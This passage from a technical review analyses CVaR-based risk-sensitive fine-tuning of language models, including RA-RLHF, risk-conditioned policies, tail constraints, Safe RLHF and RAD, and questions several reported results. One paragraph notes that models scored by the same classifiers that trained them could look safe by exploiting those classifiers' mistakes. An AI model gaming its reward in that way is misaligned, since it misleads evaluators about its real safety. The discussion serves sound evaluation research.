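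Liu and colleagues also report results for two larger models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but these do not count as confirmation. Every fixed-level safety score for Pythia-2.8B is exactly 0.05 higher than the one for Pythia-70M, and every score for the Llama model is 0.11 or 0.12 higher. Separate training runs would not produce such uniform differences when repeated runs of the same model differ by about 0.2. Liu and colleagues do not explain the pattern.

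The direction of the main result is still plausible, since a model trained on its worst outputs should do better on them than one trained on nearly all its outputs. But a new experiment is needed to test the size of the effect and the finding that strict training barely reduces performance on the safety task. Liu and colleagues have released their code, which should make this easier.

A new experiment should also use a different scorer. Both groups judged these fixed-level models with the same classifiers that supplied the training rewards, so a model that had learned to exploit a classifier's mistakes would look safe. Stricter levels may make such mistakes more harmful. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) bounds how far a learner falls short of the best policy when some human feedback is wrong. In a simplified setting, the part of the bound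 due to ordinary sampling grows as 1/√α and the part due to wrong feedback grows as 1/α, so tightening α from 0.4 to 0.1 would double the first and quadruple the second.

### The worst completions overall and for each prompt

Chaudhary and colleagues use a pooled tail, while Liu and colleagues' objective uses a per-prompt tail. The same two models can rank differently under each.

Suppose two models, C and D, each write ten completions for each of ten prompts, one provocative and nine ordinary. At α = 0.1, a model's pooled tail holds the ten completions with the highest harm scores out of its 100, while its per-prompt tail holds the highest-scoring completion for each prompt.

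| Model | Harm on the provocative prompt | Harm on each ordinary prompt | Pooled CVaR | Average per-prompt CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | All ten completions score 5 | All score 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| D | All score 0 | One completion in ten scores 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Model D scores better than model C on the pooled measure but worse on the per-prompt measure. Model C fails every time on one kind of prompt, but averaging over prompts gives that failure little weight. Model D fails occasionally on ordinary prompts, and the per-prompt measure counts those failures in full. The per-prompt average can never exceed the pooled CVaR, because taking the worst tenth of completions for each prompt is one way of choosing a tenth of all completions.

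The pooled measure depends heavily on the mix of prompts. In the Wikipedia task, 30 per cent of the training prompts were toxic and the final α was 0.2, so toxic prompts alone could fill the tail. If only one prompt in 1,000 were toxic, as might happen with ordinary users, most of a 20 per cent tail would come from harmless prompts. A developer who uses the pooled measure therefore has to choose the tail level and the mix of prompts together.

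The per-prompt measure needs more completions for each prompt. RA-RLHF samples only one, which is too few to find a tail for that prompt. Liu and colleagues sample 32 completions for each of eight prompts in their own method, but a tail fraction of 0.1 still corresponds to only about three completions per prompt.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply a risk measure at every token in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*. They object that RA-RLHF considers risk only for whole responses, although a model writes one token at a time. At the token level, the same tail fraction can put far more weight on one completion, because the weights from successive tokens can multiply. Applying CVaR at α = 0.5 to each of ten tokens can give a completion a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, about the same as a single CVaR at α = 0.001. The risk term in their training loss measures how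 far the model drifts from its starting point, so it does not directly target harmful text.

The difference between pooled and per-prompt tails also complicates the comparison of training levels. Liu and colleagues say they trained the fixed-level models with the official RA-RLHF code, which pools completions, but they evaluated the models prompt by prompt. Even in the row labelled "same as evaluation level", the training and evaluation tails therefore differ. A model trained on per-prompt tails might respond differently to the choice of α.

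## Training runs that use several tail levels

When a training run uses several tail levels, the policy can receive the level as an input and learn a different behaviour for each one. Without that input, it must learn one compromise behaviour for all levels. Liu and colleagues trained language models that receive the level. Most of the direct evidence on compromise policies comes from reinforcement learning in finance and simulated control tasks, although Liu and colleagues also appear to have trained such a policy in one of their side experiments.

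### How risk-conditioned fine-tuning works

A risk-conditioned policy writes completion y to prompt x at tail level α with probability π(y | x, α). Liu and colleagues train it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\big],\qquad Y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\alpha)$$

where G is the reward after the KL penalty and the tail is the lowest α share of rewards for each prompt. The distribution p gives equal probability to five levels: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

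Each of the 10,000 training steps works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws eight prompts and picks one of the five levels for each.
2. The policy writes 32 completions to each prompt at its level.
3. A second, much smaller network predicts the VaR, η, from the prompt and the level.
4. The algorithm scores each completion and computes u = η − max(η − G, 0)/α.
5. Both networks take a step that increases the average of u.

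The average of u is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula rewritten for rewards. All completions above the threshold have the same u, so raising their reward further does not increase it. Below the threshold, one extra point of reward raises u by 10 points at α = 0.1 but by 1.1 points at α = 0.9.

To condition the model on the tail level α, Liu and colleagues froze the original model and learned five small sets of adjustments to its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. A tiny gating network turns α into five weights that add up to 1, and the model applies the weighted sum of the adjustments. This adds about 1 per cent to the parameters of Pythia-70M. A thousand updates took 1.4 hours, against 1.3 hours for a fixed-level model, so training one model conditioned on α takes about a fifth as long as training five separate fixed-level models.

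Adjusting only the final layer worked almost as well. Writing the tail level into the prompt during training worked less well, and writing it into the prompt without any training helped little. On the safety task, the untrained model scored −2.83 on its worst 20 per cent of responses, or 0.98 with an instruction about the tail level. The conditioned policy scored 8.54.

### The guarantee at untrained levels

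Liu and colleagues' theorem, introduced in the section on combining levels, guarantees that a policy within ε of the best attainable CVaR at every training level is within ε + 2Lh of it at every level in between, where h is the largest gap between neighbouring training levels. The proof compares a level α with a nearby training level. Moving to that level changes the best attainable value by at most Lh. The policy falls short there by at most ε, and its own value changes by at most Lh on the way back. The constant is

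$$L=\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}\left(W+\lambda\kappa+\frac{W\kappa}{2}\right)$$

where W is the width of the range of possible penalised rewards, λ is the weight of the KL penalty, and κ limits how fast the log-probability of a completion can change with α.

For the levels that Liu and colleagues used, the guarantee is uninformative. Even with κ = 0, the constant is L = W/0.1 = 10W. Since h = 0.2, the spacing term is 4W, but no policy can fall short by more than W. Using the distance to the nearest training level, which is at most h/2, would halve the term to 2W, which is still too large to be informative. With the theorem as stated, reducing the spacing term to a tenth of W would take 161 evenly spaced levels between 0.1 and 0.9. Extending the range down to 0.01 would require levels ten times closer together. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their convergence result does not bound ε,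 because training may stop at a poor stationary point.

The theorem is pessimistic because it allows CVaR to change very quickly with α. In the safety experiment, the scores of models trained at the evaluation level rose only from 8.58 to 9.21 as α went from 0.2 to 0.8, or about one point per unit of α. The theorem allows for a slope of at least 120, since the average scores of untrained and trained models already differ by 12 points. Interpolating between levels was therefore much easier in this experiment than the theorem assumes.

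### Results at untrained levels

Liu and colleagues tested the conditioned policy at tail levels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, none of which they had used in training. The table gives results for the worst 20 and 80 per cent of responses. Higher scores are better for safety and sentiment but worse for toxicity.

| Policy | Safety, 20% / 80% | Sentiment, 20% / 80% | Toxicity, 20% / 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
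| One conditioned policy | 8.54 / 9.19 | 0.67 / 0.90 | 0.105 / 0.083 |
| Separate model trained at each evaluation level | 8.58 / 9.21 | 0.68 / 0.91 | 0.104 / 0.079 |
| Best of the five fixed-level models | 8.48 / 9.16 | 0.66 / 0.89 | 0.105 / 0.082 |
| Fixed-level model trained at 0.1 | 8.48 / 9.14 | 0.66 / 0.79 | 0.105 / 0.086 |
| Mixed outputs of two fixed-level models | 7.20 / 8.54 | 0.58 / 0.82 | 0.138 / 0.093 |

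The conditioned policy's safety score was within 0.04 of the separate models' scores, well inside the standard error of about 0.12. But the separate models used RA-RLHF and its pooled tail, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing one policy across tail levels. Liu and colleagues also trained separate models with their own algorithm. The conditioned policy scored slightly below those too at the training levels, so sharing one policy seems to lower scores only a little.

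The conditioned policy also gained little over the model trained at 0.1 alone. Across the four test levels, the two differed by at most 0.06 on safety and 0.003 on toxicity. Conditioning brought a sizeable gain only on sentiment, where the score on the worst 80 per cent rose from 0.79 to 0.90. The gain on safety was probably small because the safety reward measures only harmlessness and so does not penalise caution. Liu and colleagues justify looser levels by citing uses such as creative writing, where too much caution makes a model less helpful, but none of their tasks measured helpfulness.

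As a check on the ranking, a different scorer, the language model Gemma 4 31B, rated responses for safety. On the safety task, the separate models won 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons with the conditioned policy, and the best of the five fixed-level models won 41 to 47 per cent. This order matches the one under the training reward, which makes it less likely that the conditioned policy had merely learned to exploit that reward.

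Mixing the outputs of two finished models did much worse. For each evaluation level, this method averages the logits of the two models trained at the nearest levels. Logits are the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The result is a rescaled geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, which can't make a completion likely if both models give it a low probability. Suppose a cautious model refuses 98 per cent of the time and gives a balanced answer and a harmful answer 1 per cent each, while a less cautious model gives the harmful answer 98 per cent of the time and the other two 1 per cent each. The mixture refuses 48 per cent of the time, gives the harmful answer equally often, and gives the balanced answer 5 per cent of the time.

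A developer would have done better to use one of the models trained at tail levels 0.1 and 0.3 than to mix them. On the worst 20 per cent of safety responses, the mixture scored 7.20, while the model trained at 0.1 scored 8.48. On the worst 80 per cent, the mixture scored 8.54, lower than either model alone.

Liu and colleagues report similar results for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the conditioned policy's safety scores are within 0.05 of those of the separate models. But the differences between models are uniform, as they were in the fixed-level results, which makes these results doubtful too. From Pythia-2.8B to Llama, every score for mixed outputs rises by exactly 0.07, and every score for the conditioned policy rises by 0.06 or 0.07. Before fine-tuning, Llama also scores only 0.12 or 0.13 higher than Pythia-70M, a model about a hundredth of its size, even though Meta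 had already trained Llama to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The evidence for conditioning therefore depends on the results for the smallest model.

### Changing the level after training

To test whether the input level really controls behaviour, Liu and colleagues varied it while always measuring the worst 20 per cent of responses.

| Input level α | Safety | Sentiment | Toxicity |
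|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 8.42 | 0.65 | 0.106 |
| 0.16 | 8.55 | 0.66 | 0.105 |
| 0.22 | 8.48 | 0.65 | 0.108 |
| 0.26 | 7.85 | 0.63 | 0.113 |
| 0.34 | 7.12 | 0.58 | 0.123 |
| 0.46 | 6.12 | 0.50 | 0.156 |

The policy is about as sensitive to its input α as the fixed-level models were to the α used in training, so the choice of level matters just as much. Raising the input from 0.22 to 0.26 lowers the safety score by 0.63. But conditioning allows the level to be chosen after training, when a mistake is much easier to correct.

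In another test, they changed the input and evaluation levels together. The safety score rose smoothly to 9.18 at α = 0.78 and 9.19 at 0.80, then jumped to 9.67 at 0.82 and 10.62 at 0.86. With 64 responses per prompt, going from 0.80 to 0.82 adds one response to the tail. If the policy behaved the same at both levels, that response would need a score of about 35 to raise the average this much. Either the policy changes abruptly at 0.82 or the figures are wrong.

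Liu and colleagues tested other sets of levels on the safety task, which Nakagawa and colleagues did not do in either of their portfolio studies. Training on 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 lowered the scores by at most 0.05, even though it doubled the spacing term in the theorem. Training on 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 lowered the score on the worst 80 per cent from 9.19 to 9.01, which is only 1.3 standard errors. The set of levels therefore seems to matter little, but all three sets included 0.1, and the model trained at 0.1 alone did well almost everywhere on this task. A set without 0.1 would have been a harder test.

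Liu and colleagues say they have not solved the problem of choosing α. They note that no field that uses CVaR has a generally accepted procedure, and that users usually follow regulation or try several values. They mention the idea of estimating α from people's choices between risky options. They warn that someone could deliberately pick a large α to make a model less cautious. For high-stakes uses, they recommend limiting users to a tested range of levels and keeping a record of the levels chosen.

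### A policy that cannot see the level

None of these results shows whether averaging several CVaRs makes training steadier, because a policy that receives the tail level as an input doesn't have to trade off one level against another. Liu and colleagues' review of risk-averse methods for language models mentions no method that trains on an average of CVaRs at different levels.

One of their side experiments appears to do this, although they don't describe it that way. They varied the number of adjustment sets to see how much capacity the policy needed. With only one set, the gating network has a single weight, which must equal 1 whatever the value of α, so the policy can't respond to the level. Training still draws one of the five levels for each prompt, so in expectation it optimises the equal-weighted average of the five CVaRs (see the section on combining levels). This average has an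 effective sample size of half the completions, the same as a single level of 0.5.

The averaged policy did poorly on safety, scoring 7.34 on the worst 20 per cent and 8.68 on the worst 80 per cent, against 8.48 and 9.14 for the model trained at 0.1. It also did worse than that model on toxicity at all four test levels. On sentiment, it scored 0.60 and 0.84, close to the 0.58 and 0.83 of the model trained at 0.3 and roughly as expected from a compromise between levels.

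This comparison doesn't settle whether averaging helps. The averaged policy had a fifth as many trainable parameters as the conditioned one, and Liu and colleagues attribute its lower scores to this lack of capacity. The fixed-level models also used a different algorithm. A fair test would use the same algorithm to train policies at each fixed level, each with a single adjustment set, and compare them with the averaged policy.

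Policies trained with several tail levels seem to vary slightly less between training runs. On sentiment, the standard deviations were about 0.19 for the averaged policy, 0.20 for the conditioned policy and 0.25 for the fixed-level models. With five runs each, however, one standard deviation would have to be about three times another for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level. On safety, the three kinds of policy had almost the same standard deviations.

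The deviations may also be wrong. On all three tasks, the untrained model's deviations at the four evaluation levels are 0.09, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.16. This match is very unlikely to be chance, because sentiment and toxicity are probabilities between 0 and 1, while safety scores span more than ten points. Until someone explains the match, these deviations can't support a conclusion about stability.

### Averaged objectives outside language models

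Moghimi and Ku ran the most direct tests of averaged objectives in two 2025 papers. Each agent estimates the whole distribution of returns from the start of an episode, uses it to set a threshold for each tail level, and then searches for the best policy given those thresholds. It repeats these steps as the policy changes. It also tracks the reward earned so far, because an episode that has already gone well is less likely to end in the tail.

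In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku compared single levels with weighted averages on two tasks: trading an asset whose price tends to return to a long-run mean, and landing a simulated spacecraft in wind. The table gives average returns, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Training objective | Trading, all episodes | Trading, worst 20% | Landing, all episodes | Landing, worst 20% |
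|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.43 (0.03) | −1.36 (0.09) | 27.4 (12.9) | −8.1 (17.4) |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 0.56 (0.08) | −0.21 (0.04) | 22.3 (12.7) | −13.5 (14.5) |
| Equal average of the two | 1.11 (0.08) | −0.68 (0.19) | 31.7 (11.2) | −2.9 (20.6) |

In trading, the averaged objective doubled the average return compared with plain CVaR but did worse in the tail. Its tail results also varied almost five times as much between runs, a difference too large to be explained by having only five runs. This comparison favours plain CVaR, which optimises only the tail. When Moghimi and Ku judged each agent by its own objective, the deviations were 0.04 for plain CVaR and 0.06 for the equal average. An average of three levels (0.1, 0.6 and 1) had a deviation of only 0.02, so averaging had no consistent effect on stability.

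In the landing task, the averaged objective gave the best results, even in the tail. It beat plain CVaR there by 10.7 points, slightly less than one standard error, and its results varied more between runs. Training on the plain mean also gave a better tail average than training on the tail. Moghimi and Ku attribute this mainly to blindness to success, a problem that adding the mean to the objective helps correct.

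The strongest sign that averaging can steady training comes from Moghimi and Ku's later paper, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*. They trained agents to divide money between a US stock fund, a gold fund and cash, using daily prices from 2005 to 2024. The agents learned only from another agent's recorded trades. Moghimi and Ku used the first 80 per cent of the period for training and the rest for testing. The objective was a weighted average of the mean and CVaR at 0.2 over episodes of 63 trading days. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the agent that supplied the trades gets 100.

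| Weight on the mean | Test period, all episodes | Training period, worst 20% | Test period, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 (0.7) | 6.9 (3.1) | 0.9 (1.7) |
| 0.8 | 97.7 (2.3) | 8.3 (3.2) | 3.6 (5.4) |
| 0.6 | 96.3 (6.1) | 11.5 (8.5) | 5.8 (8.9) |
| 0.4 | 94.3 (5.7) | 14.4 (15.1) | 11.7 (15.5) |
| 0.2 | 84.5 (8.8) | 28.6 (24.4) | 30.7 (15.9) |
| 0 (plain CVaR) | 87.4 (16.5) | 22.7 (48.0) | 33.2 (40.6) |

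Moving a fifth of the weight from CVaR to the mean halved the variation between runs in the training period and cut it by 61 per cent in the test period. The average tail score improved slightly in training but worsened slightly in testing. A developer who can do only one run would probably prefer the averaged objective, because a single plain-CVaR run could turn out very badly. However, if this experiment used five runs per setting, like the paper's other experiments, even the 61 per cent reduction is not quite statistically significant.

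More precise estimates can explain only a small part of this reduction. Giving the mean a weight of 0.2 raises the effective sample size from 20 to 28 per cent of episodes, which would cut the standard error by about 16 per cent. Including the mean may also have kept some runs from settling on a poor policy.

Stability alone is a poor guide to the right weight. The agent trained only on the mean had the worst tail results in the table, but they were also the most consistent, because none of its runs optimized specifically for the tail.

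Moghimi and Ku also report that plain CVaR gave the highest return per unit of risk in the test period, but that result is doubtful. They give its worst drawdown as 24.5 per cent with a deviation of only 0.2 points, almost the same as for an agent trained without any risk measure. The runs' tail scores differed widely, so their drawdowns are unlikely to have been so similar.

The same paper's experiments on simulated HIV treatment and robot control compare averaged objectives with risk-neutral agents and with agents that apply a risk measure at every step. None of them includes plain CVaR over whole episodes, so they can't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of giving extra weight to the tail. The results on recorded robot data were mixed. For a walking robot, the averaged objective raised the average of the worst 20 per cent of episodes from 69.8 to 81.9 and cut the deviation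 between runs from 20.5 to 4.5. For a hopping robot, it lowered the tail average from 56.6 to 43.4. Moghimi and Ku suggest that estimates of the lowest returns were too noisy, since even an averaged objective puts most of its weight on a few bad episodes.

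## Training under a limit on the tail of harm

RA-RLHF and the risk-conditioned policy of Liu and colleagues optimise the tail of a single reward. A developer who cares about both helpfulness and harm can instead maximise average helpfulness and put a limit on the tail of harm. Let R be the helpfulness reward after the KL penalty and L the harm score. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)\le d$$

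The developer now has to choose two numbers, the tail fraction α and the limit d.

### One update of the threshold, policy and multiplier

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) showed how to solve this kind of problem in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. They write CVaR with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and move the limit into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian

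$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_{\pi,\,t}\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\left(t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,0)\big]-d\right)$$

Here λ is a multiplier that sets how much helpfulness the policy should give up to lower tail harm by one point. It is different from the KL and trading penalties that earlier sections called λ.

Each iteration samples N completions and updates three quantities, with step sizes a_t, a_θ and a_λ:

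$$t\leftarrow t+a_t\,\lambda\left(\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i\mathbf{1}[L_i\ge t]-1\right)$$

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+a_\theta\,\frac1N\sum_i\left(R_i-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\max(L_i-t,0)\right)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+a_\lambda\Big(t+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i\max(L_i-t,0)-d\Big)\right)$$

Suppose the tail level α is 0.05, the limit d on tail harm is 10, the threshold t is 20 and the multiplier λ is 0.02. In a batch of 100 completions, seven have a harm score of 30, one scores 80 and the rest score 0. Eight completions exceed the threshold when only five should, so t rises. The policy update effectively subtracts 4 points from the reward of each completion that scores 30 and 24 points from the reward of the one that scores 80. The estimated tail harm is 20 + 130/5 = 46, which is 36 over the limit, so λ rises too.

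The batch's actual CVaR is 40, but the formula gives 46 because t is too low. A wrong t can only make the estimate too high, so a poor threshold makes λ rise more than it should. Chow and colleagues avoid this by giving t the largest steps, the policy smaller ones and λ the smallest. They prove that with these step sizes the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, provided some policy keeps CVaR strictly below the limit.

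### How the tail level and the limit interact

That proviso can fail when a developer tightens α and leaves d alone. Suppose a model answers some prompts and refuses the others. A harmful completion always scores 100. It occurs in 1.05 per cent of answers and, because some attacks get through, in 0.05 per cent of attempted refusals. With d = 10, the limit allows the following:

| Tail fraction α | CVaR if the model refuses everything | Largest share of prompts it may answer |
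|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 2.5 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.005 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 50 | The limit is impossible to meet |

At α = 0.001, even a model that refuses everything is 40 points over the limit, so the multiplier λ rises at every update and never settles. Chow and colleagues cap λ and double the cap whenever λ reaches it, which means their algorithm would keep doubling the cap. The developer would end up with a useless model that still exceeds the limit.

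In this example, all harmful completions are equally bad and rarer than α, so the limit caps their frequency at αd/100, and only the product of α and d matters. Setting α = 0.05 and d = 10 gives the same rule as α = 0.01 and d = 50, or a limit of 0.5 on average harm. The tail level has a separate effect only when some harms are worse than others. With d = 4, for instance, model A from the first section passes at α = 0.05 and fails at α = 0.04, while model B passes at both.

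A developer who lowers α without intending to require more caution should therefore raise the limit d. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 requires a limit five times higher if all harms are equally bad, but only about 50 per cent higher for a heavy tail with ξ = 1/4, where CVaR grows as α^(−ξ).

The multiplier λ is also an unreliable sign of how demanding the limit is, because the weight on a tail completion is λ/α. If each extra answered prompt in the example adds the same helpfulness, λ settles at a value proportional to α. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 would then raise λ at first, while the policy is over the limit, but eventually leave it at a fifth of its old value.

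Sampling noise also disturbs λ, which is another reason to change λ slowly. With t = 0 and 128 completions per batch, a single score of 100 adds 16 points to the estimated CVaR at α = 0.05 and 78 points at α = 0.01. With d = 10, the estimate is 10 points under the limit for a batch without a harmful completion, and at α = 0.01 it is 68 points over for a batch with one.

### Limits on average harm

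Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought constrained reinforcement learning to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Annotators ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the first ranking and a cost model on the second, using the safety labels to set the boundary between safe and unsafe responses at zero cost. They then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B in three rounds, adjusting a multiplier during training.

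In Safe RLHF, Dai et al. originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. They judged this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead, which corresponds to CVaR at α = 1. Safe responses have negative costs, so nine responses at −10 can offset one harmful response at +90.

Most later work still limits average harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets this limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) doesn't change the model's weights and instead trades reward against harm as the model generates text. Liu and colleagues also describe Prompt Risk Control, which can bound CVaR without fine-tuning by choosing among prompts.

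### When a tail limit costs too much

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested how often a tail limit is compatible with good performance. They used simulated control tasks, not language models. They counted the safety violations in each episode of up to 1,000 steps and set a limit of 25 on the CVaR of that count at α = 0.1.

The results differed by type of task. In a navigation task with many hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints, including two that used CVaR during training. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130. In running and hopping tasks, several methods met the limit and kept a high return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can control the tail only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In navigation, safe episodes either earned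 almost nothing or were rare. However, all the successes were in running and hopping tasks and all the failures were in navigation, so some other difference between the two types of task could be responsible.

Their own method penalises the worst quarter of predicted costs, a looser level than the worst tenth they used for evaluation. They also trained a version that penalises the average cost, and compared both versions on two tasks. Both met the limit in all three runs, and the average-cost version earned more reward on the one task with equal training time. The tail level in the penalty therefore made little difference on these tasks, where safe and rewarding behaviour was easy to find.

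For both versions, Tetteh and Fleming chose a fixed multiplier by hand for each task. In a single run with a multiplier that adjusted itself, the final policy had a return of −628, compared with an average of 2,656 with the fixed multiplier. One run is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the concern about noisy multiplier updates.

### Dominance over a reference model

The right d depends on α, so a developer could set the limit relative to an existing model, as Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the trained model's whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model, the supervised fine-tuned model that training starts from.

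Let Q(q) be the harm score at position q when one ranks completions from least harmful (q = 0) to most harmful (q = 1). The comparison uses first-order stochastic dominance, which here requires

$$Q_\pi(q)\le Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)\quad\text{for every } q$$

In other words, whatever score one picks, the trained model exceeds it no more often than the reference does. Every spectral risk measure has the form ρ_w = ∫ w(q)Q(q) dq with weights that are never negative, so

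$$\rho_w(\mathrm{ref})-\rho_w(\pi)=\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;0$$

because neither factor under the integral is ever negative. A model that passes this test is at least as good as the reference on CVaR at every tail level, and on every weighted average of CVaRs. The developer wouldn't have to choose a level at all.

However, requiring dominance can rule out a much safer model. Suppose the reference is model B, which scores 4 on a tenth of its completions, and a new model scores 10 once in 10,000 completions and 0 otherwise. The new model's CVaR is lower than B's at every tail fraction above 1 in 4,000, but it fails the dominance requirement because B never scores 10.

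Dominance is also very hard to verify in the far tail. If two models have the same continuous distribution of scores and each writes N completions, the chance that the first has the lower score at every rank is 1/(N + 1), or about 1 per cent for N = 100. Even if a trained model produces severe harm half as often as the reference, the worst completion in two equally large samples, one from each model, comes from the trained model about a third of the time.

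### The constraint that RAD uses

Chittepu and colleagues relax dominance into a condition on the total improvement:

$$G_w=\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

This counts the positions at which the trained model is better and ignores those at which it is worse. Let W_w be the matching total for the positions where it is worse. The change in the spectral risk measure is the difference between the two, so the constraint guarantees only that

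$$\rho_w(\pi)\le\rho_w(\mathrm{ref})-\kappa+W_w$$

A policy could lower 99 per cent of scores by 11 points and raise the worst 1 per cent by 500. With equal weights and κ = 10, it would pass, since G is 10.9. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth doesn't prevent this, because a policy could still improve most of that tenth and worsen the rest of it. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the full guarantee needs W_w to be zero and say that it typically approaches zero by the end of training. However, they report only G_w − W_w, so readers can't check this.

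The relaxed constraint also brings back the choice of tail level, because a developer has to pick the weights w before training. If W_w is zero and the weights are those of CVaR, the constraint becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mathrm{ref})-\kappa$$

This is an ordinary tail limit in which the reference model sets d. With model A as the reference and κ = 1, the limit would be 2.8 at α = 0.05, 18 at 0.01 and 99 at 0.001. Because the limit rises as α falls, it is less likely than a fixed d to be impossible to meet. But the limit is lax if the reference model is bad, as with model A, whose worst completion scores 100. At α = 0.001, a trained model would pass with a completion almost as harmful.

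### How RAD trains the policy

Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes two completions for each prompt, and a cost model scores them.
2. The algorithm pools the scores and computes quantiles q₁ to q_N, to compare with those of the reference model.
3. It calculates s_i, the amount by which the total improvement would grow if quantile q_i fell slightly. This uses a smoothed form of optimal transport, which measures the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another.
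4. Each completion with cost L gets a bonus of λ Σ s_i 1[L ≤ q_i], including any quantile weights, on top of its helpfulness reward.
5. The multiplier λ rises if the total improvement is below κ and falls if it is above.

Apart from the effect of smoothing, s_i is zero wherever the trained model is worse than the reference, because the constraint excludes those positions. The bonus therefore does not directly train the policy to improve parts of the tail that have got worse.

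A second weakness is that Chittepu and colleagues use an approximation that leaves out a hard-to-estimate quantity, the density of scores around a quantile. This density affects how far the quantile moves when the policy changes. Scores are sparse in the far tail, so a small change in probability moves a quantile there a long way.

With CVaR weights, including the density changes what the policy learns. If the density is included and every tail quantile is better than the reference, the bonus beyond the VaR v falls by (L − v)/α, as in the gradient of Tamar and colleagues. Without the density, the bonus falls steadily with rank, from 1 at the VaR to about 0 for the worst completion, so the worst completion loses the same amount whether it is 10 points beyond the VaR or 1,000. Ranks are much less noisy than extreme scores, so omitting the density probably makes training steadier, but it discards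 the information about severity that distinguishes CVaR from a count of bad outputs.

### What RAD achieved

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on prompts from BeaverTails, a data set with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. They trained one set of models for each of seven weightings, with κ = 10. For comparison, they also trained with Safe RLHF, using an average cost limit of −10 because the starting model's average cost was about 0. In a second test, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses to adversarial prompts from HarmBench was less harmful. The table gives means over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties.

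| Training method | Safe responses on BeaverTails | HarmBench: beats Safe RLHF | HarmBench: loses to Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% (0) | 12% | 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% (0) | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% (5) | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, VaR at α = 0.1 | 88% (10) | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, CVaR at α = 0.1 | 97% (0) | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% (3) | 34% | 29% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% (0) | 25% | 26% |
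| RAD, power weights | 96% (1) | 30% | 21% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% (1) | 28% | 20% |

The last four weightings rise smoothly towards the worst outcomes, so each one is a mixture of many tail levels.

The equal-weights version serves as a control because it uses the same algorithm but optimizes the average. It did no better than Safe RLHF, so the gains seem to come from weighting the tail more heavily rather than from comparing distributions. Judging by the published differences, the CVaR version reduced CVaR at α = 0.1 by about two-thirds more than Safe RLHF did, but reduced average cost by about 8 per cent less. It also scored lower than Safe RLHF on helpfulness, whereas the versions with Wang, power and exponential weights scored about the same as Safe RLHF.

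The BeaverTails figures come from the same cost model that guided training. On HarmBench, where the judge was independent, the CVaR version's four-point lead is well within the variation between runs. The version with power weights has the most convincing lead, at 30 per cent against 21, but even this shows only how often its responses were less harmful, not how harmful its worst ones were.

These results give little support to the idea that combining levels stabilises training. The share of safe responses varied by no more than one point between runs for three of the four smooth mixtures, but it varied just as little for CVaR at a single level. The experiment included only one CVaR level, so it can't show how much the choice of α matters.

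### Risk measured token by token

In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead use a nested risk measure, as they did in earlier work on risk-aware preference optimisation. The calculation starts with the harm scores of finished completions and works backwards. The risk of a partial completion is the CVaR, over possible next tokens, of the risk after that token is added.

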